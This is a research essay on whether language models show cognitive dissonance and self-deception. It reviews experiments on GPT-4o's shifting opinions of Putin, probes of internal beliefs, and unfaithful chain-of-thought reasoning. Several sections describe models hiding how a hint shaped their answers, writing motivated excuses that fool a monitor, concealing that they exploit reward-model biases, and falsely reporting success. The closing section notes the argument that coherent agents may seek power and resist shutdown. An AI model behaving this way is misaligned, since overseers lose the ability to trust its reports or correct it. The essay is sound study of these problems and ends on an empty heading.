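### Thirty-nine laboratories

By then, most researchers had stopped varying the payment and varied people's freedom to refuse instead. Someone told to write an essay can blame the experimenter for it. She can't do that if the experimenter first reminded her that she was free to refuse, so she should feel more dissonance and change her mind more.

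Vaidis and colleagues based their test on a 1983 experiment with ten people in each group and a very large reported effect (d = 2.40). For the new test, 39 laboratories in 19 countries recruited 4,898 people, and the main analysis included 3,822 of them. At nearly every university, two groups of students wrote arguments for raising tuition fees, which most of them opposed. The experimenter reminded one group that they could refuse and simply told the other to begin. A third group, also free to refuse, suggested other policies for the university to look into. Afterwards, everyone rated their support for the policy and how they had felt while writing.

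| Group | Felt free to refuse (1–9) | Support for the policy (1–9) | Uncomfortable (1–5) | Conflicted (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argued for the policy, free to refuse | 6.50 | 2.60 | 2.13 | 2.61 |
| Argued for the policy, told to do so | 4.44 | 2.66 | 2.16 | 2.66 |
| Wrote about other policies, free to refuse | 6.91 | 2.14 | 1.87 | 1.89 |

The reminder made students feel much freer to refuse, but it made no difference to their support for the policy (d = −0.03). The margin of error was narrow enough to rule out an effect close to the 0.81 that an earlier review had found for induced compliance experiments. Arguing for the policy made students support it slightly more than writing about something else did (d = 0.26), whether or not they felt free to refuse.

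The students who argued against their own view also felt more uncomfortable and conflicted, as Festinger would have predicted. It is less clear whether these feelings changed their minds. Among those who had been free to refuse, the most uncomfortable students supported the policy least. They may have been uncomfortable because they were the firmest opponents, or stayed uncomfortable because they had not changed their minds, and the experiment was not designed to settle this.

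Some students may also have persuaded themselves. A student who has to argue for higher fees might think of a reason she finds convincing, such as smaller classes. She could dislike the exercise without that affecting her opinion.

Some researchers are now looking for dissonance outside the laboratory. *Cults, Conscripts, and College Boys* combines studies of military conscription and fraternity hazing with new archival work on *When Prophecy Fails*, Festinger's account of a group that expected the world to end. On current evidence, the effect in humans is smaller than the early experiments suggested, and researchers still dispute its cause. Both points matter when assessing claims that language models show dissonance.

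### GPT-4o's essays about Putin

In *Kernels of Selfhood*, Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025) ran induced compliance experiments on OpenAI's GPT-4o. They asked the model to write an essay of about 600 words on Russian president Vladimir Putin, then asked what it thought of him.

Their first study had 150 conversations, 50 for each of three kinds of essay. In two groups, they told the model it could freely choose whether to argue that Putin was a good or a bad leader, but that they had enough essays on one side and needed more on the other. In the control group, the model wrote about the normal distribution, or bell curve.

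The researchers then announced an unrelated task. They asked the model to ignore the essay and give its "true perceptions" of Putin, based on its broad knowledge. It rated his leadership, effect on Russia, economic policies and vision, each from 1 to 7. The researchers asked each question in a separate branch of the conversation, so that no answer could influence another.

GPT-4o rated Putin higher after writing an essay praising him than after writing one about statistics (d = 2.16), and lower after writing one criticising him (d = 1.80). This happened even though the researchers had told it to disregard the essay.

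A second study used 900 conversations to test whether choice mattered. Half of the prompts offered the model the same choice as before. The other half told it that it must write a particular essay, and added "I insist". The table shows the model's average rating of Putin, on a scale where 0 is the average of all the conversations and 1 is one standard deviation above it.

| Essay | No choice | Apparent choice |
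|---|---|---|
| For Putin | 0.85 | 1.24 |
| The normal distribution | −0.10 | 0.01 |
| Against Putin | −0.91 | −1.08 |

The gap between the model's ratings of Putin after writing favourable and critical essays was 1.76 without a choice of essay and 2.32 with an apparent choice. Most of the increase came from the favourable essays, where choice had a large effect (d = 0.98). The effect for the critical essays was small (d = 0.25). It was statistically significant when the researchers scored the model's words but fell just short of significance when they scored its numbers. They scored both because the two sometimes disagreed. For example, the model might describe Putin as "slightly to somewhat bad", which is 2.5 on the scale, and then give him 3.5.

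The Harvard Gazette's *Can AI be as irrational as we are?* reports that the model rated Putin's leadership 1.5 points higher, and his effect on Russia two points higher, after choosing to praise him than after choosing to criticise him.

### Comparing the effect with people's

Lehr and colleagues call these effects enormous and say experiments on people do not produce any this large. The difference between the two Putin essays had an effect size (d) of 3.23 without a choice and 4.18 with one.

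The comparison exaggerates how much more the model's answers shifted than people's. The same difference between two averages gives a larger d when individual answers vary less. People's answers vary a lot because they hold different opinions and understand the scale differently. One model's answers vary much less across repeated conversations. In one of Lehr and colleagues' pilot studies, the model rated Putin's effect on Russia at 4.93 after a favourable essay and 2.03 after a critical one. That 2.9-point difference is large on a seven-point scale, but the d was 18.8 because the model gave nearly the same rating each time after the same kind of essay.

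For a similar reason, holding 900 conversations with GPT-4o is more like asking one person the same questions 900 times, erasing his memory after each, than like interviewing 900 people. The conversations provide strong evidence of how GPT-4o responded to these prompts in late 2024, but little evidence of how a different model would respond.

Festinger's theory applies to people who argue against what they believe. The students in the 39 laboratories opposed higher fees, but GPT-4o had no clear overall opinion of Putin to contradict. In the first pilot, after an essay on statistics, it rated his leadership 3.98, where 4 meant "neither good nor bad". When the researchers then demanded an essay about him, a favourable one raised the rating to 5.24 and a critical one lowered it to 2.88. A neutral opinion conflicts only mildly with either essay, so Festinger's theory gives little reason to expect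 such large shifts in both directions. Bem's theory fits better, because he thought people rely most on their own behaviour when they have no strong opinion.

### Whether the choice was what mattered

GPT-4o produces each word in response to the text before it, so a conversation that contains 600 words praising Putin is likely to continue favourably, just as a glowing restaurant review is likely to end with a high score. Lehr and colleagues call this a context window effect, after the stretch of text a model can take into account at one time. They accept that it may explain part of the shift, including the large shift when the model was given no choice, but argue that it can't explain why an apparent choice made the shift larger, because the conversation contained a similar essay either way.

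The researchers checked whether the model had written better essays when it had a choice. Another model, Claude 3.5, rated all 600 essays on Putin for clarity, how favourable they were, what the writer seemed to think of him, and how much they would satisfy a reader who already agreed. The researchers had planned to ask how persuasive the essays were, but Claude would not rate any favourable essay about Putin as persuasive. The essays differed slightly, and adjusting for these differences reduced the effect of choice only from 0.56 to 0.53 standard deviations.

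This check rules out the simplest version of the objection, but four ratings cannot capture everything about an essay. Nearly all the essays scored close to 7 out of 7 for clarity, for example, so that rating could not distinguish between them. A stricter test would place the same essay after each kind of prompt, which researchers can easily do with a language model but cannot do with a person.

The two prompts differed in wording as well as in choice. One asked for a case that Putin was either a good or a bad leader, and explained which kind of essay the researchers were short of. The other asked for one side only and added "I insist", which might suggest a user with strong feelings about Putin. In *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant*, Cummins and colleagues (2025) object that prompt details that seem irrelevant can change a model's answers in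 extreme and unintuitive ways, and that an effect of wording is no evidence that the model has anything like a self. In *Reply to Cummins et al.* (2025), Lehr and colleagues answer that they claimed only that GPT-4o mimics human dissonance and never said it was sentient. They also present new data that they say invalidate the critics' evidence.

The essay shifted the model's opinion in all twelve pilot studies, but the effect of choice was less consistent than in the main experiment. It was clear in the first two pilots and uncertain in the third and fourth. The researchers suspected that OpenAI had updated the model in the meantime. They then had the model confirm, after each essay, that it had or had not chosen freely, and the effect returned in most of the next five pilots. The effect was not clear for the question about Putin's leadership style in either of the two pilots that included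 it.

The Harvard Gazette reports that essays about two other leaders, Xi Jinping of China and Abdel Fattah El-Sisi of Egypt, confirmed the result. These were small pilots, with 10 to 20 conversations in each group. Choice had no significant effect in the first pilot about Xi, but it did in the second, which included the extra question about choosing freely. For El-Sisi, choice had an effect only with the favourable essays.

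The last pilot, which used OpenAI's programming interface instead of the ChatGPT website, gives the best reason to doubt that the model was responding to a sense of choice. When asked to confirm that it had chosen freely, the model often replied that it had had no choice. If its shift depended on treating the essay as its own decision, these denials should have weakened the effect. But the gap between favourable and critical essays was 2.2 standard deviations after the prompt that offered a choice and 1.3 after the prompt that gave an order, and the gaps were almost the same when nobody asked the model about its choice. The pilot had only about 20 conversations in each group, so this is far from conclusive, but it suggests that something in the wording mattered more than whether the model considered itself free.

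### Three explanations and what they predict

GPT-4o's behaviour has at least three possible explanations. The model may have a functional counterpart of dissonance, an internal state that arises because the essay conflicts with its opinion and leads it to change that opinion. It may be imitating people, having learned from text that someone who has just argued for a view tends to speak well of it. Or it may only be continuing with the same slant as the essay.

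All three explanations predict that the model's original opinion would return if researchers deleted the essay and everything said about it, because writing the essay does not change the model's parameters. But a student who has persuaded himself that the pegs were interesting may still think so after he has forgotten the lie.

Researchers would learn more by deleting only the essay and keeping the request, with a note that the model had agreed and written the essay. They could also keep the essay but say that someone else had written it.

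| Explanation | Essay deleted, record of writing it kept | Essay kept, attributed to someone else |
|---|---|---|
| Functional dissonance | Opinion still shifts, if the essay went against it | Little or no shift |
| Imitation of people | Opinion still shifts, and more after a choice | A smaller shift |
| Continuation of the essay | Most of the shift disappears | Opinion still shifts |

Lehr and colleagues left the essay in view in every conversation they describe, so their results cannot separate continuation from the other two explanations in this way. Deleting the essay would not separate functional dissonance from imitation either, because a model that imitated dissonance reduction well would change its opinion in the same circumstances as someone who was really reducing dissonance.

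Imitation has an advantage in explaining the choice effect, though. Lehr and colleagues treat sensitivity to choice as a hallmark of human dissonance and take it as a sign that GPT-4o has developed "some functional analog to the human sense of self". But in the 39 laboratories, having a choice made no difference to the human participants. If GPT-4o had learned the effect from how people really behave, it would be strange for the model to show it so much more strongly than they do. But textbooks and articles have described the effect for decades, and GPT-4o presumably learned from many of them. The prompts closely follow the standard wording of these experiments, so a model that predicts how such a scene usually continues might produce the textbook result.

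A language model could also imitate cognitive dissonance without relying on textbook accounts of it. Bem's onlookers could predict the students' ratings without feeling any discomfort themselves, because they could infer an opinion from an act. A language model learns to make the same kind of inference in pretraining. For example, if a character in a novel volunteers to defend an unpopular politician, a reader expects him to like the politician more than if his employer had ordered him to.

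Lehr and colleagues think the effects most likely reflect mimicry, but still consider them important because a model that mimics a human weakness will act on it. If a company asks an AI system to draft the case for buying a supplier and then asks it whether the purchase is wise, the answer may be biased whichever explanation is correct. Asking the second question in a new conversation would be a simple precaution.

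### Simulated participants

If an imitation of dissonance can pass for the real thing, it should be possible to build one deliberately. In *Stabilising Generative Models of Attitude Change*, Matyas, Cunningham and colleagues (2026) built one with Gemma 2, an older version of Google's Gemma. They had the model play the participants in three classic experiments, including the one with the pegs. Each participant had a personality, invented memories and a story about how they had found the study's advertisement.

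The researchers turned Festinger's theory into a series of questions that the model had to answer before the participant acted. The model summarised the participant's situation, listed three relevant attitudes and three relevant beliefs, and looked for inconsistencies. If it rated an inconsistency as important, the program recorded that the participant felt discomfort. The model then proposed three ways to resolve the conflict by changing a belief, an attitude or a plan, and the participant adopted the most plausible one. In one run, a participant named Priya had just found the peg task tedious when the experimenter offered her $5 to tell a man named Bob that she had enjoyed it.

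For Bem's theory, the model went through a shorter series of three questions, in which the participant reflected on their own behaviour. The series included no search for conflict and no discomfort.

Both versions reproduced the classic pattern in all three experiments. So did a third, based on Elliot Aronson's theory that dissonance arises only when an act threatens a person's view of themselves as good or competent. An observer could not have told from the ratings alone which participants had "discomfort" in their program. Even in Festinger's version, the discomfort was a sentence that the model wrote and later read.

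Unlike GPT-4o, Gemma 2 did not change its attitude in any of the experiments when it played the participants without such a series of questions. The two models' experiments were not very alike, since Gemma was speaking for an invented character who had told a short lie, while GPT-4o was giving its own assessment of a famous politician after writing a long essay. Still, the contrast suggests that a language model does not automatically adjust its attitudes to fit what it has just done.

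Matyas and colleagues also had to adjust the simulations by hand before the results became stable. In early versions, every participant was in a café just before the appointment, which created unintended conflicts because some characters would not have chosen to sit in one. The researchers instead let each character start somewhere that suited them. They regard such adjustments as a way to discover what the original theories left unstated. Because the adjustments were made with the aim of matching the classic results, the matches are not independent evidence for any of the theories.

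### Other things called dissonance

Some studies of language models use "dissonance" for reactions that Festinger would not have called dissonance. Qi and Lerman (2026), in *Confident but Conflicted*, use it for a model's response to evidence against a view it has stated. They asked four models to rate their agreement with 12 health claims, then showed them a counter-argument and asked again. They varied the supposed source from an anonymous internet user to the World Health Organization, and the evidence from a small pilot study to a large randomised trial.

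A model's score was the number of points it moved divided by the strength of the challenge, which was the source's rank multiplied by the evidence's rank, each from 1 to 4. A model that moved two points in response to a source ranked 2 and evidence ranked 2 would score 2 / (2 × 2), or 0.5. On clearly false claims, average scores ran from 0.02 for Qwen3.5-9B to 0.26 for Llama 3.3. All four models moved more on claims that exaggerated a real effect or stated a reasonable point too absolutely.

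This is mostly how an open-minded reader should respond. Someone who softens an overstated opinion after hearing about a large trial has learned something, and discomfort isn't needed to explain the change. Dissonance in Festinger's sense would be easier to recognise if a model kept its first answer and criticised the trial. Qi and Lerman found no consistent tendency for models to do this.

They also compared these shifts with internal uncertainty in the two open-weight models, measured from the probabilities assigned to each possible answer. In Qwen, larger shifts were correlated with a mismatch between the model's stated confidence and its internal certainty. In Llama, they were correlated with a change in internal uncertainty. Both correlations were below 0.2, so each measure accounted for less than 4% of the variation. Measuring internal uncertainty is the right kind of approach because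 it doesn't rely on the model's own account of itself, although uncertainty is not the same as discomfort.

Kundu and Goswami gave three models 200 variations on 20 scenarios meant to provoke dissonance, and reported contradictions and extensive rationalisation. Language models wrote the scenarios, and another model scored the answers, giving up to 4 points for contradiction, 2 for coherence, 3 for the complexity of the justification and 2 for stability when the context changed slightly. A higher total was supposed to mean more dissonance. The researchers do not mention reversing any of these scores before adding them. If they didn't, a stable, coherent and well-argued answer with no contradictions would get 7 points, while an incoherent answer full of contradictions and with no justification could get only 4.

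Even with better scoring, elaborate justification would be weak evidence of dissonance in a language model. Developers train assistants to explain their answers, so a long explanation may just be normal behavior. The explanation may also have little to do with how the model produced the answer.

### What would show discomfort

Lehr and colleagues found that GPT-4o's stated opinions moved towards what it had just written. They did not measure anything that could count as discomfort, and they say their results do not suggest the model experiences dissonance as people do. Dissonance in people includes discomfort by definition, so showing that a model has dissonance requires evidence of at least a functional version of that discomfort.

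The human experiments suggest how to test a language model for dissonance. Researchers would first need a topic on which the model has a firm and stable opinion, which GPT-4o did not have about Putin's leadership. They would then look for an internal state that becomes active when the model argues against this opinion, but not when it writes an equally one-sided essay it agrees with or edits someone else's essay. They might measure this state with emotion vectors like those found in Claude. The state should also subside once the model has changed its opinion or found an excuse, as tension does in people.

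Researchers would still have to show that this state causes the change of opinion. Zanna and Cooper had to use a harmless pill and a false story to influence how people interpreted their discomfort. With a language model, researchers could suppress the state directly while leaving the essay in place. If the model then kept its original opinion, but still changed it when they suppressed an unrelated state of the same strength instead, they would have good evidence of functional dissonance. If suppressing the state didn't reduce the shift in opinion, the essay would be enough to explain it.

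## Whether language models deceive themselves

GPT-4o changed what it said about Putin after writing an essay about him, but we cannot tell from its words alone whether it still represented its earlier opinion internally. A self-deceived person has access to information against what they claim to believe, so finding self-deception in a model requires comparing its statements with its internal states, then working out what caused any difference.

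### What would count

Suppose an AI agent tries to repair a program, the tests show that the repair failed, and the agent reports that it worked. The agent has deceived itself if three things are true. First, its activations carry the information that the tests failed. Second, it still concludes that the repair worked and relies on that conclusion, for example by building new features on the broken code. Third, something that favours good news, such as training that rewarded reports of success, caused the false conclusion.

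The agent made an error if it misread the test results, and it lied if it told its user that the repair worked but quietly kept looking for the bug. It may also not know how it works. If asked how it found a bug, it might describe a sensible method that it never used, because it has no record of what it did.

Shkolnikov (2026) gives the example of a guessing game in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*. A user asks a model to secretly choose a number from 1 to 10 and reply only "DONE". Later the user asks for the number, and the model says 7. If someone repeats the game with the same text up to that question, the model is in the same state each time, but its answer can vary because models usually pick each word partly at random. So the model had not settled on 7 beforehand and had no earlier choice to misreport.

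Chance can also produce what looks like a lie. Shkolnikov imagines a system that flips one coin to decide whether to trade on inside information and another to decide whether to admit it. A quarter of the time it trades and keeps quiet, although nothing in it favours deceit. A better test is whether a model makes false statements more often when they benefit it. Denying an illegal trade it made would benefit the model, but confessing to one it did not make would not. If the model is much more likely to make the false denial than the false confession, the advantage of misleading someone is probably part of the cause.

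That test would not separate a liar from a self-deceiver, since both have a motive. One possible clue is the measure in *Confidently Deceptive* (2026), which asks models to report both how confidently they would defend an answer and how likely it is to be true. The gap is

Γ = c − b

where c is the confidence in defending the answer and b is the reported chance that it is true. A lawyer with a weak case might report 90% and 40%, a gap of 50 points. A self-deceiver should report a small gap, because they would think the answer was true as well as defensible. But both numbers come from the model's own account of itself, so researchers also need a way to look inside.

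### Reading a belief from activations

Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Dissonance*, made an early study of gaps between what models say and what they represent. Despite the title, they were not looking for discomfort. In their opening example, a model asked whether Sting is a police officer favours "yes", while a reading of its activations favours "no". (Sting is a singer whose band was called the Police.)

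They took such readings with a *probe*, a small program that learns to predict something from a model's activations. Researchers give the model many questions with answers they know to be right or wrong, and record its activations each time. The probe learns a weight for each number in the activations, adds up the weighted numbers, and converts the total z into a probability that the answer is correct:

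p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

If there were only two numbers, 2 and 1, with weights of 1.5 and −1, z would be 2 × 1.5 − 1 × 1 = 2, and p would be about 0.88. Real probes use hundreds or thousands of numbers.

The table shows how often GPT-J, an early open-weight model, favoured the right answer, and how often the probe did.

| Questions | Asking the model | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| General yes-or-no questions | 61.8% | 62.5% |
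| Science exam questions | 84.1% | 88.6% |
| True and false factual claims | 50.4% | 71.0% |

The results in the last row are weak evidence of any kind of deceit, including knowing the truth and saying something else. Liu and colleagues found that most disagreements between the model's answer and the probe occurred when at least one was unsure. Only the factual claims produced many cases in which the probe was confidently right and the model confidently wrong, and the probe also made many mistakes on those claims. The probe also had the advantage of learning from examples. When the researchers gave another model, GPT-2 XL, similar training, its answers beat the probe on two of the three sets of questions.

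Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026), in *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*, studied two larger models, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemma 3 27B. They told the model something false, such as that Fiat makes the Infiniti QX, which Nissan makes, and then asked it who makes the car. As the model reasoned, they copied its internal states into a separate run of the same model, which had to continue the phrase "Sure, I'll tell you about". If the continuation mentioned Nissan, they counted the state as carrying that answer. Their score was the share of states that carried the true answer minus the share that carried the false one.

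When the prompt suggested no false answer, the median score was 0.45 in Gemma and 0.61 in Llama. When it asserted one, the scores fell to −0.35 and 0.21. The suggestion therefore changed the models' internal representations as well as their answers. Strengthening the answer a model had not chosen shifted its preference towards that answer in 67% to 85% of cases, depending on the model and task, compared with 50% by chance. This is better evidence than a probe alone, because it shows the internal state affects the answer.

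The two answers competed inside the model, much as a self-deceived person's beliefs might. But a model that accepts a false claim about Fiat may just be trusting the user, and nothing suggests that it wants the claim to be true.

Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues also tested whether the models could report these states. After seeing 30 labelled examples, the models had to classify an answer's internal strength as low, medium or high. Their accuracy ranged from 34% to 54%, compared with 33% for guessing. A model with so little access to its own states could easily misreport a belief without any motive to do so.

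### How the readings can mislead

Self-deception requires more than the truth being encoded somewhere in the network. As Liu and colleagues point out, a probe can find information that the model never uses. For example, a probe might detect from the agent's activations that the tests had failed, even if that information didn't affect anything the agent did afterwards.

The meaning of a probe's reading can also change during a conversation. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) reports that claims a model represents as factual at the start can look non-factual by the end, and vice versa, while its representations of unrelated facts mostly stay the same. If a probe's reading conflicts with what the model says late in a conversation, the model may be contradicting its belief, or the probe may no longer be measuring belief.

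Sometimes a model says something false because its belief has changed. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) told Google's Gemini in its instructions that it was Qwen, a rival model. Gemini then said it was Qwen, which looks like a lie if one assumes it still believed it was Gemini. But they found it very hard to make Gemini drop the claim. By contrast, when Gemini was playing a character, such as a Secret Service guard who lies to the president, telling it to stop role-playing almost always brought back its usual identity. They conclude that the Qwen instruction probably changed what Gemini believed about itself. That would make the false statement sincere, but it wouldn't be self-deception, because Gemini had no stake in being Qwen.

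### Reasons that leave out the cause

Many recent models write out their reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer. The reasoning is *unfaithful* if the written reasons are not the real ones. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, traces a common test for unfaithfulness to Turpin and colleagues, who showed in 2023 that a suggested answer could influence a model's answer even when its explanation didn't mention the suggestion.

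Researchers ask a multiple-choice question without help, then ask it again with a hint that points to a particular answer. If the model switches to the hinted answer, they check whether its reasoning mentions the hint. Chen and colleagues ran this test on reasoning models in 2025. According to Young, when a hint had changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint only 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%.

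Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight models, using hints that pointed to wrong answers. The rate of acknowledgement ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model size explained little of the difference. The kind of hint mattered a great deal:

| Hint | Acknowledged when it changed the answer |
|---|---|
| "You gave this answer in an earlier conversation" | 35.5% |
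| An expert believes this is the answer | 53.9% |
| A hidden label marks this as the answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone got this answer from the key without permission | 79.4% |

The models were more open about cheating than about deferring to an expert or to their own supposed past answer. People also like to think they reached a conclusion on the merits. But the models could have learned this pattern from how people write, since people rarely explain an answer by saying they gave the same one before.

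These rates depend on the test and on how the responses are judged. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's test, nearly twice its earlier figure, perhaps because Young's hints were more explicit. When two automated methods were used to judge the same responses, the overall rate was 69.7% with one and 82.6% with the other. Newer models still follow wrong hints, though less often than the models in the 2025 study.

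Young also searched the models' text for words connected with the hints and found them in about 87.5% of the written reasoning but only 28.6% of the final answers. Young suggests that the models recognise the hint's influence and suppress mention of it. If so, they are hiding that influence from the reader rather than from themselves. The gap could also be a matter of style, because a final answer normally sums up the case for an option and leaves out how the writer came to consider it.

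### Working backwards from an answer

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied how such an explanation arises inside the model Claude 3.5 Haiku. They built an approximate copy of the model out of parts with recognisable meanings, traced which parts influenced which, and checked the result by suppressing those parts in the real model.

To find the square root of 0.64, the model worked out the square root of 64, and its written steps matched its internal computation. It could not calculate the cosine of 23,423, but it wrote that it had used a calculator. It had no calculator, and the researchers found no sign of a real calculation.

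In a third problem, the model had to find the same cosine and multiply it by 5, and the user said he had worked it out by hand and got 4. The model divided 4 by 5 internally, wrote that the cosine was 0.8 as if it had calculated it, and then multiplied by 5 to get the user's answer. When the researchers suppressed the parts of the model that represented 4, 5 or the division, it became less likely to write 0.8. When they changed the user's suggested answer, the supposed cosine changed to match. Similar suggestions did not change the model's answer to the square root problem.

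This is motivated reasoning, which means starting from a conclusion and looking for steps that lead to it. It is not self-deception, because the model had no better estimate of the cosine to ignore. Lindsey and colleagues could not explain why the model started from the user's answer, and their method gives satisfying results for only about a quarter of the prompts they try.

Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026), in *Catching rationalization in the act*, looked for a more general sign of such reasoning in three small models. Using cases where the reasoning did not mention the hint, they trained probes to detect whether the hint had changed the answer. Before a model began its reasoning, the probes could partly predict whether it would switch to the hinted answer, scoring 65% to 82% on a scale where 50% is guessing and 100% is perfect. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Decoding Answers Before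 Chain-of-Thought*, likewise found that models often settle on an answer before they write the reasoning that supposedly leads to it.

Probes could also detect the hint inside the models. In one of Mirtaheri and Belkin's tests, a probe identified the hinted option 99% of the time at the start of the reasoning, hardly more often than chance in the middle, and 95% of the time near the end. The models seemed to return to the hint as they approached their answers. But probes could also find the hint when a model had rejected it, so its presence does not prove that it caused the answer. The researchers also did not test whether the model still represented its original answer while arguing for the new one, as self-deception would require.

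### From a reward to an excuse

Training can give a model a motive that later instructions forbid. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues rewarded models for pleasing simulated users, some of whom gave good feedback for harmful behaviour. The models' reasoning almost always justified the harmful acts as good for the user, even when this required misreading the situation.

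Howe and Carroll (2025), in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, set up the conflict deliberately, using Llama 3 8B. In one version, the model advised people who could have a smaller reward now or a larger one later. The excuse developed in steps:

1. The model wrote 16 responses to each question, each with reasoning and a recommendation. A program gave a point for recommending the immediate reward.
2. Training made the best-scoring response more likely and the worst less likely, reasoning included. The researchers repeated this for ten rounds.
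3. They then gave the model a list of principles that called for the greatest long-term benefit, and told it to work through them.
4. The model increasingly recommended the immediate reward anyway, and interpreted the principles to support it. In one case it played down the larger reward by suggesting that it might not be needed in a year.

The same thing happened when the researchers reversed the reward and the principles, and when they trained models to take risks, avoid risks or comply with harmful requests. One model argued that writing a racist essay would help society by making people angry, which would lead to action against racism.

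We can only infer why the model makes excuses instead of openly breaking the rule. Training has made one recommendation very likely, and the prompt requires a discussion of the principles. The easiest way to satisfy both is to write a discussion in which the principles favour that recommendation. A model could do this without feeling any conflict.

Howe and Carroll distinguish motivated reasoning from unfaithful reasoning, in which a model's explanation misreports how it reached its answer. Motivated reasoning may accurately record a biased process. It is closer to self-deception because the bias affects the thinking itself.

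Howe and Carroll's test of automated monitoring suggests how such an excuse might affect the model that writes it. They used the original Llama 3 8B, without the extra training, to check whether responses followed the principles. In a growing number of cases, it spotted a violation when shown only the answer but approved the same answer after reading the reasoning. A more capable monitor made this mistake in at most 2 of about 60 cases. A model also reads its own excuse while producing the rest of its response, so the excuse might mislead it as it misled the monitor. This is another inference, since Howe and Carroll did not examine the model's activations.

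The experiment was also limited to one small model, and all the training examples rewarded the unwanted behaviour, which no developer would do on purpose. In most versions, the prompt also asked the model for its view of the right response before it considered the principles, which makes excuses more likely. Removing that question made the model follow the principles more often, but in most settings it still followed them less as training went on.

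### Whether persuading raters is the cause

On Trivers's theory, people deceive themselves because a sincere belief persuades others better than a lie. Training never rewarded Howe and Carroll's model for persuading anyone, including the monitor that its excuses fooled. In the tasks about money and risk, a program scored only the model's recommendation, not how convincing its reasoning was. The excuses look more like a by-product of a reward that conflicts with an instruction, much as Mercier sees human self-deception as a by-product of other mental habits.

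Training that rewards models for convincing raters is closer to the human case. The following is inference, not a finding. If raters read a model's reasoning as well as its answer, an honest admission in the reasoning would lose the model its reward, as a blush might lead an audience to stop believing a liar. The reasoning would then serve as an outward sign of what the model believes. Such a sign is one of Yudkowsky's three conditions for self-serving belief, and chatbots otherwise seem to lack it.

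Written reasoning is much easier to fake than a blush, so training might only teach the model to hide its real reasons. Howe and Carroll cite earlier work in which penalising bad reasoning had that effect. Faking is harder when a model needs its written steps to solve the problem, because false steps would lead it to a worse solution. Pressure towards sincere false belief should therefore be strongest on difficult tasks where raters want a particular conclusion. Researchers could test this by training two copies of a model on the same tasks, with raters who read the reasoning of only one. They could then probe both copies to see whether either had come to represent the raters' preferred conclusion as true.

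Lindsey and colleagues examined a model that other researchers had trained to exploit the supposed biases of reward models, which are automated stand-ins for human raters, and had penalised for mentioning those biases. One supposed bias was towards poems that end with a verse about the poem itself. The model concealed its aim when asked, but an internal representation of the biases was active in all 100 short conversations that Lindsey and colleagues tested. Suppressing this and related representations cut the probability of such a verse from about 48% to 12%.

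The model's denials therefore contradicted information that still guided its behaviour, as a self-deceived person's would. But the penalty had directly trained the model to stay silent, so concealment is the simpler explanation. The model would have deceived itself only if it also relied on its denials, for example by predicting that its next poem would have no extra verse.

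## Why a mind with one purpose may still be in conflict

The contradictions in today's language models may be faults that more capable systems will lose. Yudkowsky thought in 2001 that designers could spare an AI inner conflict by giving it one ultimate goal. Others in AI safety have since gone further, arguing that inconsistent preferences do an agent so much harm that any sufficiently intelligent one will get rid of them, whatever its designers intended.

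### Paying to go in circles

Suppose someone choosing a home cares equally about cost, space and the journey to work, and ranks three homes on each:

| Concern | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | Cottage | House | Flat |
| Space | House | Flat | Cottage |
| Journey to work | Flat | Cottage | House |

A woman choosing between a house, a flat and a cottage compares them two at a time on cost, space and journey, and prefers whichever wins on more counts. The house beats the flat on cost and space, the cottage beats the house on cost and journey, and the flat beats the cottage on space and journey. Her ranking on each count is consistent, but her overall preferences form a circle.

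An agent with these preferences owns the flat and will pay one unit of money for any swap it prefers. A trader offers the house in exchange for the flat and one unit, and the agent accepts. The agent then pays a unit to swap the house for the cottage, and another to swap the cottage for the flat. It has its original home back and is three units poorer. The trader can repeat this until the agent has no money left, which is why philosophers call the scheme a *money pump*. Preferences that reverse as time passes, like those of Ainslie's hyperbolic discounters, can expose an agent to similar losses.

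An agent that knew all three offers in advance could avoid this simple version. It would foresee that trading for C would lead it back to A with three units gone. Since it prefers B to A, it would stop at B, having paid one unit for a swap it wanted. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson's 2022 book describes more elaborate pumps, meant to work even on agents that know every offer beforehand.

### What von Neumann and Morgenstern proved

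In the 1940s, the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern worked out when an agent's choices fit a single measure of value, called utility. Their theorem covers choices between gambles as well as between certain outcomes. It requires four things of the agent's preferences:

- *Completeness*: given any two options, the agent prefers one or is exactly indifferent between them.
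- *Transitivity*: if it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C.
- *Independence*: if it prefers A to B, it also prefers a coin toss between A and C to a coin toss between B and C.
- *Continuity*: if it prefers A to B and B to C, then a gamble between A and C is better than B when A is likely enough, and worse than B when C is likely enough.

If an agent's preferences meet all four conditions, there is a way to assign utilities so that it always prefers the option with the highest expected utility:

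expected utility = p₁u₁ + p₂u₂ + …

where each p is the probability of an outcome and each u is its utility. Suppose a traveller likes Rome best, camping next and staying at home least. Set the utility of Rome at 1 and of home at 0. If she is indifferent between camping and a 60% chance of Rome with a 40% chance of home, camping has a utility of 0.6. A coin toss between camping and Rome is then worth 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 1, or 0.8, so she should prefer it to a 75% chance of Rome with a 25% chance of home.

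The home buyer's preferences break transitivity, so no set of utilities fits them. The usual argument in AI safety generalises from her case. An agent whose choices don't maximise expected utility will sometimes follow a *dominated* strategy, one that is worse than another in some respect the agent cares about and better in none. A sufficiently advanced agent won't do that, so its preferences will be coherent, meaning that they fit a single measure of value. People who accept this argument often add that such an agent would probably seek power and resist being shut down.

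### Preferences with gaps

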